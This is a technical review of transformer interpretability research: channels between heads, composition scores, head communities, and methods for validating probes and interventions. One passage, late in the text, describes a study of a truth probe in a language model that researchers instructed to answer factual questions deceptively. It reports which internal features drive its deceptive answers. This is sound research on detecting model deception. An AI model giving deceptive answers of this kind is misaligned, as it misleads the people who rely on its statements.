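Saha and colleagues separated the grammatical structure of a sentence from its meaning in three language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They used one subspace to retrieve sentences with the same structure and another to retrieve paraphrases, and linear maps again did much better than groups of neurons.

Like a probe, retrieval can't show whether the model uses the content subspace to recognise objects. Shuffling the labels for content and style brought both ratios down to about 1, so the map depends on real structure in the representation. Another control replaced style with a digit's category, which the content already determines, and the map failed to separate category from content. But some maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. Such a map can magnify differences too small for the rest of the network to use, and only an ablation could rule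 this out.

### Why the studies disagree about neurons

Han and colleagues found modules among neurons when they separated domains such as arithmetic and language. Saha and colleagues separated syntax from semantics and mostly needed subspaces. One reason for the difference is that arithmetic and grammar seldom depend on the same feature of a prompt, so a model can handle them with different neurons. Almost every sentence, however, has both a structure and a meaning, which a model has to process together. Han and colleagues treated syntax and semantics as part of a single domain, language, so their result is compatible with the two sharing neurons.

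The two groups also studied different parts of the network. Han and colleagues studied neurons inside the MLPs, where the nonlinearity somewhat favors keeping functions on separate neurons. For language models, Saha and colleagues used a layer's output averaged over all the tokens, which belongs to the residual stream and doesn't favor this separation. The type of nonlinearity also matters. Saha and colleagues found modules among the neurons of recurrent networks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, but not among those of networks with tanh.

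The tests also set different standards. Han and colleagues selected the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. These sets could overlap, and a set could pass without being sufficient for its task. Saha and colleagues trained two blocks that couldn't overlap and had to hold enough information for a readout to perform each task. Their search can fail to find separate groups of neurons in a network where a few highly specialised neurons pass Han and colleagues' test.

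Their models also differ in size, so no one can tell from the two sets of results how much each of these differences matters. Researchers could find out by searching for subspaces in the large models that Han and colleagues used, removing those subspaces, and measuring the damage on the same 46 tasks.

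## Measuring the channels between parts of a transformer

Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and for reasoning, but did not trace how one set passes its results to the other. In a transformer, anything the two sets exchange has to travel through the residual stream, which also carries the output of all the other components.

A channel in this shared stream is narrow if it has few dimensions, and private if few components write to it or read from it. The link in the maze program is both. If a third part of the program also read the two numbers, to draw a map on a screen, the link would be just as narrow but no longer private. A pattern that a probe found in the numbers might then matter only for the map, and a researcher who changed the numbers to influence the next move would also change the map.

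The residual stream is too small for every component to have a wide private channel. In GPT-2 small it has 768 dimensions, and each of the model's 144 attention heads writes to a 64-dimensional subspace. Only 12 of these subspaces fit in the stream at right angles to each other, enough for the heads of one layer. MLP neurons also write to the stream, and Anthropic points out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have done so outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Some neurons and heads seem to free up space by writing the negative of what they read. Even so, private channels can be common only if they are much narrower than 64 dimensions or tolerate some interference.

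### A score for the link between two components

An attention head sets the weight it gives to an earlier token by matching a query, computed from the current token's stream, against a key, computed from the earlier token's stream. The head copies a third quantity, the value, from each token. An earlier component can therefore influence a head through its queries, keys or values. Changing the queries or keys affects which tokens the head attends to, and changing the values affects what it copies.

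Induction heads, which let a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text, depend on the key route. Suppose a text contains "Zorvik laughed" and later "Zorvik" again. A previous-token head in an early layer adds a record of the preceding token to each token, so "laughed" carries a record of "Zorvik". At the second "Zorvik", the induction head's query matches this record, and the head copies "laughed" as its prediction.

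In 2021 Anthropic proposed a composition score that measures such links from the weights alone:

C = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix the earlier component writes with, R is the matrix the later one reads with, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the query and key routes, R is the product of the head's query and key matrices, so a key direction that no query can match adds nothing to the score. Anthropic applied the score to pairs of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) extended it to neurons and to the model's input and output matrices, and renamed it the coupling coefficient.

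For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the first one's writing direction and the second one's reading direction. It is 1 if the two directions lie on the same line, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are perpendicular. Wang shows that for components oriented at random, the average of C² is 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. With 768 dimensions, a typical chance value of C is √(1/768) ≈ 0.036, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. GPT-2 small has 623 million pairs of neurons in which one could feed the other. By chance, about 14 of these pairs would have a C above 0.2 and none would have a C above 0.5, but Wang found 140,927 above 0.2 and 2,066 above 0.5.

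Heads read and write along many directions, and for them the score is a weighted average:

C² = sum over all pairs of directions of (reader's share × writer's share × cos² of the angle)

The shares show how the squared strength of each matrix is divided among its directions, so C depends on how many directions the components use as well as how closely those directions align. If two components each use the same single direction, C is 1. If they use the same 64 directions, all equally strongly, C is 0.125. If they share just one of the 64 and the others are random, C is about 0.039, barely above the chance value of 0.036. A working one-dimensional channel between two heads may therefore barely raise their overall score.

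The forum post *formalizing composition* describes an alternative score from Nick Turner and Jack Strand, which divides ‖RW‖ by the largest value it could have, given how strong each component's directions are. The 64 shared directions would then score 1. Wang defends the original score, arguing that two components coupled equally along every direction show no selective alignment. The original score therefore suits a search for narrow channels, but a low C does not rule out a wide one.

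### Channels one or two dimensions wide

*Talking Heads*, by Jack Merullo and colleagues, encountered the problem of hidden channels in a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" occurs twice, and inhibition heads pass this information to a mover head, which then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary". Earlier experiments had shown that these heads interact, but their composition scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

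Merullo and colleagues found the channels after splitting each head's matrix with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of 64 components, each with one reading direction, one writing direction and a strength (the singular value). In one inhibition head, a single component's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The link from the duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads ran mainly through two components. But no component stood out in the link from a previous-token head to an induction head, so a link can work without being concentrated in a few components.

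Merullo and colleagues then replaced an inhibition head's output with a chosen point along the single direction in which the head writes. Moving the point one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the prompt, and moving it the other way made the mover head avoid the second, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a name's position rather than the name itself. An interchange intervention on the inhibition channels, using pairs of nearly identical prompts, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5% and flipped its answer in 35% of cases.

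These channels account for only part of the link. The intact model scored about 0.7 on a scale of the mover head's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. When each inhibition head kept only its best-connected component, the score fell to 0.3, so other components contributed more than half of the effect.

Another experiment showed how little such a channel can hold. The model read a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and had to name the missing one. Three inhibition components span a three-dimensional space, and different regions of that space directed the mover head to different items on the list. The regions shrank as the list grew, and they began to break up at nine or ten items. Setting the three values by hand to suit the correct item raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, it raised accuracy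 to about 51%, which the unaltered model reached only with four.

The inhibition channel is narrow, but only partly exclusive to this circuit. The same heads are active on lists in ordinary web text, such as "serotonin, dopamine, and", where the model should not repeat an item, so the channel seems to serve one fairly general function in many contexts. The mover head also has strong links with components of at least four other heads that earlier studies of this circuit had not identified.

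Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, use the same decomposition to describe a head as a set of gates. Each component of the query-key matrix pairs a query direction q with a key direction k, and the attention score from one token to another is

score = sum over components of (strength × receiving token's position along q × source token's position along k)

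A component contributes to the attention between two tokens only if one has a nonzero projection onto its query direction and the other onto its key direction. The value matrix then determines what information moves between them. In Llama 3.2-1B, one head has a query direction that responds to words about festivals and a key direction that responds to months, holidays and seasonal events. The head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", and setting the strength of that component to zero weakened this attention. Another pair of directions in the same head responds to places. The evidence is mostly illustrative, since a language model wrote the descriptions of the directions, and Cho and colleagues note that this method can also produce plausible descriptions of random directions.

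If one head can hold several unrelated channels, the head is too large a unit for a writer or reader. It can also be too small, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input, and the pieces in the attention layers typically extended over several heads.

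### A map of every pair of heads

Merullo and colleagues knew which heads to examine. Wang instead scored every possible link in seven models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, without choosing a behaviour first. Scoring the links in GPT-2 small took 15 seconds.

Between 70% and 89% of head pairs in each model, averaged over the three routes, were more than two standard deviations above or below the chance level. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs scored above chance on the key route and 34% below it. On the value route, only 25% were above and 65% below, so most heads write where later heads do not pick up values. In untrained models, only 2% to 3% of pairs were that far from chance on either side. In Pythia-160m, strong links formed within the first 1,000 training steps, while most of the unusually weak ones appeared later and kept becoming more common until the end of training. Anthropic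 remarked in 2021 that most heads compose less than random matrices would, although a software bug had caused an error in its figure of the scores.

The low scores suggest that training keeps some pairs of heads apart, which is a step towards privacy. The high scores suggest the opposite, because nearly half of all pairs in GPT-2 small score above chance, so a head typically writes to directions that many later heads read. Scoring far from chance is also a weak test, because the baseline is randomly oriented heads, and trained heads tend to favour some of the same directions. Wang ran a stricter test, comparing each pair with others that use the same route and are the same number of layers apart. Only 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links in GPT-2 small stood out.

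Wang used these links to divide the heads into structural modules, called communities. A standard clustering algorithm found five, with 19 to 38 heads each. Every community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, and the median link skips over several layers. There is therefore no layer where one community's output is complete and becomes the next one's input, and a probe on the stream between two layers receives the output of all five communities at once.

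The communities are also far from separate. Their modularity score Q, which is the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected by chance, is 0.283. Wang does not report how many links run inside communities, but if all heads have similar numbers of links, chance would put about 0.213 of the link weight inside communities of these sizes. The actual share would then be about 0.283 + 0.213 ≈ 0.50, leaving about half of the link weight between communities. Wang also gives no Q for a shuffled version of the graph as a control.

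### Removing a community

One community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small contains all five of the model's best-known induction heads. To test whether this community is a functional module for copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The model can predict the second block only by copying from the first, so Wang measured copying by how much lower the prediction error was on the second block. Wang then froze the output of selected heads at its average and recorded how much of this difference in error disappeared.

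| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads removed | Community removed except those heads | Whole community removed | Random heads from the same layers | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
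| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

In GPT-2 small, removing the community reduced copying by 94.7%, while removing another random draw of heads from the same layers reduced it by only 1.9%. But Wang chose this community because it contained the five induction heads, so removing it was bound to reduce copying somewhat. Removing only the other 25 heads is a more informative test, and it reduced copying by 72.9%, compared with 2.8% for matched random heads. These 25 heads also compensate for one another. Removing the main previous-token head alone reduced copying by 1.9%, and removing the other 24 reduced it by 13.5%, which together is far less than the effect of removing all 25. Clustering by weights therefore found heads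 that matter for copying but that testing one head at a time would miss.

GPT-2 medium gave an equally clear result. The results for the other models are harder to interpret. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads was almost as damaging as removing the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community includes 43% of all heads, so the random heads from the same layers had to include 222 of the community's heads.

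Even in GPT-2 small, this is only half of a double dissociation. Wang did not test whether removing another community leaves copying intact, or whether this community is needed for other abilities. It probably is needed for them, because it also contains two of the three mover heads in the circuit for names. Removing it also raised the error on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for removing the five induction heads alone.

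The community's input from the MLPs is not narrow either. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly their writing directions matched the reading directions of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the top 100 neurons reduced copying by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers, so any contribution from the neurons comes from hundreds of them.

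### Two directions that copying needs

Wang's strongest candidate for a narrow channel is a plane in the residual stream, which Wang found in three steps:

1. Score each direction by its total coupling with all the attention matrices and the model's input and output matrices, and keep the ten leading directions.
2. Choose the two of these that are most closely tied to a token's position relative to its identity, because copying depends on position.
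3. Remove the stream's component along these two directions before every layer and before the final prediction.

This removed 82% to 96% of copying in six models. In Pythia-6.9B, the plane takes up 2 of 4,096 dimensions. The table also shows the results of removing random planes, and of removing the two directions along which the activations vary most on ordinary text, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The number after each slash is the rise in prediction error on ordinary text, in nats.

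| Model | Wang's two directions | Activation PCA | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

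The damage to the models' predictions on ordinary text is severe. A rise of 1.3 nats means the model's probability for the correct next token falls to about a quarter of its former value on average, and a rise of 9.7 nats divides it by about 16,000. Guessing uniformly among the models' roughly 50,000 tokens would give a total error of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models end up about as bad as guessing. A model that can no longer predict ordinary text should also fail at copying, so its failure does not show that the two directions had a special role in copying.

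Removing Wang's directions had a more specific effect in the GPT-2 models. It changed the error on the first random block by at most 1.1 nats, while the error on the second block rose almost to the level of the first. Removing the activation PCA directions reduced copying slightly more in two of the three models, but it harmed predictions on ordinary text much more. Removing the two main directions of the position encoding reduced copying by 31% in GPT-2 small and by only about 2% in the two larger models, so Wang's two directions are not simply the ones these models use to encode position.

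Even in GPT-2 small, heads isolate copying better than directions do. Removing the community of 30 heads destroyed slightly more copying than removing the plane did (94.7% compared with 92.3%), and it did less than a third as much damage to ordinary text. This is to be expected, because the first step of Wang's method selects directions that many components read and write, which practically guarantees a shared channel. Information about position is useful for much more than copying, so the channel can be essential for copying and still serve other computations. A probe there would read a signal that many parts of the model use, and an edit would disturb them all.

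### Possible and actual traffic

A map of the weights shows which components could communicate but, as Wang states, not which ones do. If the maze program had a strong connection that passed on the colour of the walls, but every maze it received had grey walls, the connection would score highly and carry no information. The gates that Cho and colleagues describe have a similar effect, since a strong component of a head transmits nothing unless two tokens activate both of its directions.

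The closely aligned pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small have a median correlation of 0.31 in their activity on natural text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is some evidence that strong links are in use, though correlated activity does not show that one neuron drives the other.

The scores are also less exact for many recent models, including the Pythia family. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between two tokens. Merullo and colleagues considered it impossible to calculate query and key scores cleanly for such models. Wang's formula leaves out the rotation, so it describes the links at only one distance.

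Measuring how much information actually passes between components requires activations. Murphy could measure this by limiting what each head transmitted during training, but ordinary models have no such limit. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the overlap between the subspaces that heads use, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary. In their small model, the heads that attend to the previous token moved information through largely separate subspaces, so components that appear to do the same job can use fairly separate channels.

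*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces channels on individual prompts. Given a head that attends from one token to another, its method, ACC++, looks for a small subspace and a small set of earlier components writing into it, such that the head would not have attended to that token without their contributions. This identifies the writers, the reader and the channel for one event. But a channel that is unused on a thousand prompts may be used on the next, so even many such traces cannot establish that a channel is private.

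## How probes are validated

If a probe trained to predict a quantity from a candidate interface is right 95% of the time, the network may have computed that quantity and sent it across. But the probe may instead have computed it from other information there, or memorised a pattern in its training examples. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases or show that the module on the other side uses the quantity, so researchers also need controls and interventions.

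### Usable information

A deterministic network calculates every layer from its input, so no layer can contain more information about a quantity than the input does:

I(layer; quantity) ≤ I(input; quantity)

Here I(a; b) is the amount of information a provides about b. A picture of a maze already determines the path to the cheese, and a probe powerful enough to solve mazes could compute the path from the raw pixels. Decoding the path from a later layer therefore doesn't show that the information is new there.

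Layers differ in how easily a limited probe can extract the information. A linear probe would fail on the pixels, because no weighted sum of their brightness gives the path, but it might succeed at a layer where the network has already done the search. A probe's accuracy thus measures usable information, meaning information that a probe of that kind can extract. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how language models represent future events, credits this view to Pimentel and colleagues (2020) and treats probing as a way to study how a network organises information it already had.

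When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a nonlinear reader can extract.

### Control tasks and probe capacity

A probe can score well by memorising. Suppose it has to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that the probe could identify the word "walk" from its activations and learn that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the activations contain no information about the word's role in the sentence.

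Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A researcher gives every distinct word a random label, relabels all the texts accordingly, and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only learn them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

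selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how much this control can matter. In six language models, a probe for an object's colour had the right answer among its ten best guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probe did as well or better in every model, perhaps because a few common colours cover most objects. Without the control, all six results would have looked like successes. In one model, a probe for a word's broader category (such as "animal" for "dog") did much better than its control, scoring at least 93% on the real task and at most 20% on the control.

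A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising a state's position. One control shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outscored this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

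Selectivity can also be misleading. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), it was negative for two grammatical properties, because memorising a random label for each word was easier than decoding properties that depend on the rest of the sentence. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method had 94% accuracy on parts of speech and 74% on the control. By this measure it was the least selective method tested, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that all accuracy on the control comes from the probe. If a layer clearly encodes the identity of the current word, a probe can easily learn random labels for words, so the control score depends partly on the layer. Researchers should therefore report both scores, not only the difference between them.

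Another safeguard is to limit what the probe can compute. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to almost any proposed algorithm. They recommend starting with the simplest probe and treating a property with caution if only a complex probe can find it. A finer measure is description length, roughly the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message must include the probe, so a complex probe improves the result only if its extra accuracy outweighs its extra length.

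### Untrained networks and linear representations

Even a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) traces this to a classical result about random features. If a layer computes enough random nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function of that input. In the paper's simulations, networks received a scrambled version of two numbers, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network once the layer was about 100 neurons wide.

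Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a probe's success doesn't depend on what the network learned. In DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, linear probes for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes explained 88% of the variance. With random weights, the same architecture gave 33%. But the probes' penalty on large weights had disadvantaged the random network, and choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised its figure to 66%.

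Beating this baseline still doesn't show that the quantity is a main axis of the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also ran the prediction backwards:

reverse score = variance in the activations that the quantities predict ÷ total variance in the activations

In the simulation, a network trained with strong weight decay had a reverse score of 0.99 and an untrained one about 0.2, although both allowed near-perfect decoding. In DINOv3, the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% for random weights. Twelve quantities can't explain all the variance of a layer that varies in hundreds of directions, so it is fairer to compare each score with the highest one possible. In one of the two drawing styles, the pretrained model reached 35% of that maximum and the random one 5%. The probes also had to work in the other drawing style, where the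 correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one.

A quantity can be important even if its reverse score is low. Probes decoded positions better from larger DINOv3 models, though positions accounted for less of those models' variance, and Kutluozen and colleagues note that the score undervalues features on low-variance or overlapping directions. The three-dimensional channel in GPT-2 that directs attention to items on a list might score badly for this reason. The result about random features is more useful at an interface, because a linear probe that reads only two numbers has very few combinations to choose from, while a 768-dimensional residual stream is wide enough for many accidental successes.

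### Removing what the probe found

None of these controls show that the network uses the quantity. Researchers can test this by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether performance drops, but the removal often leaves the information in the activations.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this on small networks trained to track a running state, such as how deeply brackets are nested. In one transformer, removing the probe's direction reduced the network's accuracy by almost a third. But a new probe, trained on the altered activations, was exactly as accurate as the old one. The same happened in every case Jiang checked.

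Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y just as well. If the network uses the first copy, the removal makes it fail even though the layer still contains y. If it uses the second, its output stays the same even though it needs y. Neither result therefore shows whether the network needs y.

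A more thorough method fits a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe does better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy when all the directions found this way were removed, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. One model lost only 0.02% of its relative accuracy when Jiang removed a single direction, but almost all of it when the whole subspace was removed. In the pretrained models, probes worked best several layers after the layer where removal did the most damage, so a peak in probe accuracy is a poor guide to where the network uses the information. Because the probes are linear, the method may miss information encoded nonlinearly.

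### Interchange interventions

Removing a component can show only that the model performs worse without it. An interchange intervention tests a more precise prediction by copying an internal value from one input's run into another's. For example, a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activation with the stored one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark.

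The same can be done with a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1,

new activation = activation on B + (A's position along v − B's position along v) × v

Everything perpendicular to v keeps its value from input B. In the maze program, if the first number encodes whether the path goes left or right, copying it from a maze where the path goes right should send the mouse right. Damage to the program could easily make the mouse move at random, but is unlikely to produce the predicted move repeatedly. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

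The direction doesn't have to come from a probe. Distributed alignment search finds one by training directly on the results of interventions:

1. Choose many pairs of inputs, and work out what the output should be after each swap if the hypothesis is right.
2. Start with a random direction and carry out the swaps.
3. Measure how far the outputs are from the predictions, and use gradient descent to adjust the direction. The network's own weights stay fixed.
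4. Repeat until the error stops falling, then test the direction on new pairs.

To find a subspace instead, the search learns a rotation of the activations and swaps several of the rotated coordinates.

Wu and colleagues applied this to the task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence ending "John gave a drink to" with the name that appeared only once. They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first. Swapping a single direction in the residual stream produced the predicted name about 70% of the time. But when they searched the output of each attention head in the relevant layer separately, no head scored above 0%, so no single head wrote the direction.

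### How a penalty changes a probe's direction

Alignment search requires a known correct output for every swap, while an ordinary probe requires only labels. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found that whether an ordinary probe finds a direction similar to the one from alignment search depends on the penalty on the probe's weights, which many probing studies treat as a routine detail.

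Linear regression without a penalty chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions. The problem then separates into one small problem for each direction, with the solution

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance along the direction + λ/n)

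where n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, λ is 0, so a direction along which the activations barely vary can get a huge weight. Take two directions, only one of which the network uses:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ/n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The penalty reduces the angle between the probe and the direction that the network uses from almost 89 degrees to 0.3 degrees. The unpenalised probe still predicts well because the activations move so little along the unused direction (typically by 0.01) that even a weight of 10 changes the prediction by only about 0.1, compared with about 0.5 for the used direction. Sampling noise alone can produce the small covariance. With 100 examples and a target that has a standard deviation of 1, it typically gives an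 unrelated direction a covariance of 0.001.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people born in the 20th century. For each pair of people, they copied the activation along one direction from the first person's run into the second's, and recorded the decade of birth the model then predicted for the second person. The intervention error is the squared difference, in decades, between this prediction and the first person's actual decade of birth.

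| Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Penalised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe decoded best, but intervening with it gave the same error as not intervening. The penalised probe did almost as well as alignment search. It mostly ignored a direction with a variance of over 25,000, so it wasn't just following the largest variance. Even the best direction gives limited control. Its error of 6.4 corresponds to a typical miss of about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 decades for no intervention.

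All the figures in the table come from the data that Emneby and colleagues used to fit the directions. Their penalised probe also had the lowest intervention error of about a dozen candidates with different penalties, so its 7.1 is probably slightly too low, and the 6.4 for alignment search may be as well. In a separate check with a fifth of the data held out, the unpenalised probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's barely changed (0.27 to 0.28). An ordinary test of accuracy on new examples would therefore have revealed the problem in this model.

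Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't always reveal that it relies on directions the network doesn't use. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, it has to track the probability of each state, and the correct output for any set of these probabilities is known exactly. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe's decoding error was less than a tenth of the penalised probe's, yet changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's directions had almost no effect on the output. Some unused directions must have a small but reliable correlation with the probabilities, so more data wouldn't help. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. Their theory covers only probes for continuous quantities, whereas most probes are classifiers.

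### Features that a probe reads and a model ignores

A probe's direction can also mix features that the model uses with features that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it.

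Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The probe's reading changed most when Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that only the probe relied on. Judging the interventions by that reading would have ranked the features in almost the reverse order of their effect on the model's answers.

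The contrast was smaller on held-out statements, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Part of the contrast also comes from the selection method, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their estimated effect on the answer. A changed answer isn't necessarily a true one, either. In one test, 86 of 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False".

Information that is similarly decodable from two networks can have very different effects in them. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. For each model, they took the direction from the average activation for images to the average for text, and removed it while the model worked on text-only problems. Some problems required following directions on a map described in words, and others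 evaluating logical expressions.

| Measure | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, image-understanding path |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all dimensions: is the final position ahead or behind? (67% by always guessing the more common answer) | 84% | 83% |
| Probe on the one direction: navigation or logic problem? | 100% | 73% |
| Effect of removing the direction | Navigation fell by 27.6 points, logic rose by 5.6 | No significant difference between spatial and logic problems |

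The full probes recovered about as much spatial information from BAGEL as from Chameleon, but removing the direction had a selective effect only in Chameleon. Nobody could have predicted this from the one-direction probes. Chameleon's perfect score was at most about one standard deviation above the average for random directions, because navigation and logic problems use such different words that many directions separate them. BAGEL's score of 73% was 2.65 standard deviations above the random average.

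A null result for one direction doesn't rule out other uses of the information, so BAGEL may still use its spatial information. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 dimensions instead of one, accuracy fell by 20 points on spatial problems and by 32 on the controls, so the spatial information may be mixed with information that every task needs. The direction from BAGEL's image-generation path did have a selective effect, of 16.8 points.

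Conversely, intervention can succeed where decoding fails. In most of the models that failed the control for object colours, *Steerable but Not Decodable* found a direction that, when added to the model's activations, could make it name an object's colour, but none of the decoders tested could recover the task from the activations.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce exactly the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden units:

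hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The signal goes through the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call this unit dormant.

We can copy the position along the direction halfway between the first two units from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By the usual standard, the intervention is a complete success, even though the direction doesn't include the third unit. The position along the direction differs between the two runs only because of the first unit, which can't affect the output. Copying it changes the output by switching on the second unit, which is normally off.

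Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the same task with two names. Alignment search found a direction inside an MLP layer, and copying the activation along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Yet copying the activation of the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. The layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, copying along the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream lost much less of its effect in the same kind of test, with the reduction falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

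Wu and colleagues, who include developers of alignment search, replied that these are facts about distributed representations, not illusions. They showed that the stripping test also rejects the third unit in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The stripped version of that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 on the same inputs. They also considered the GPT-2 result too weak to need explaining, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a few components with partial effects could together change the answer.

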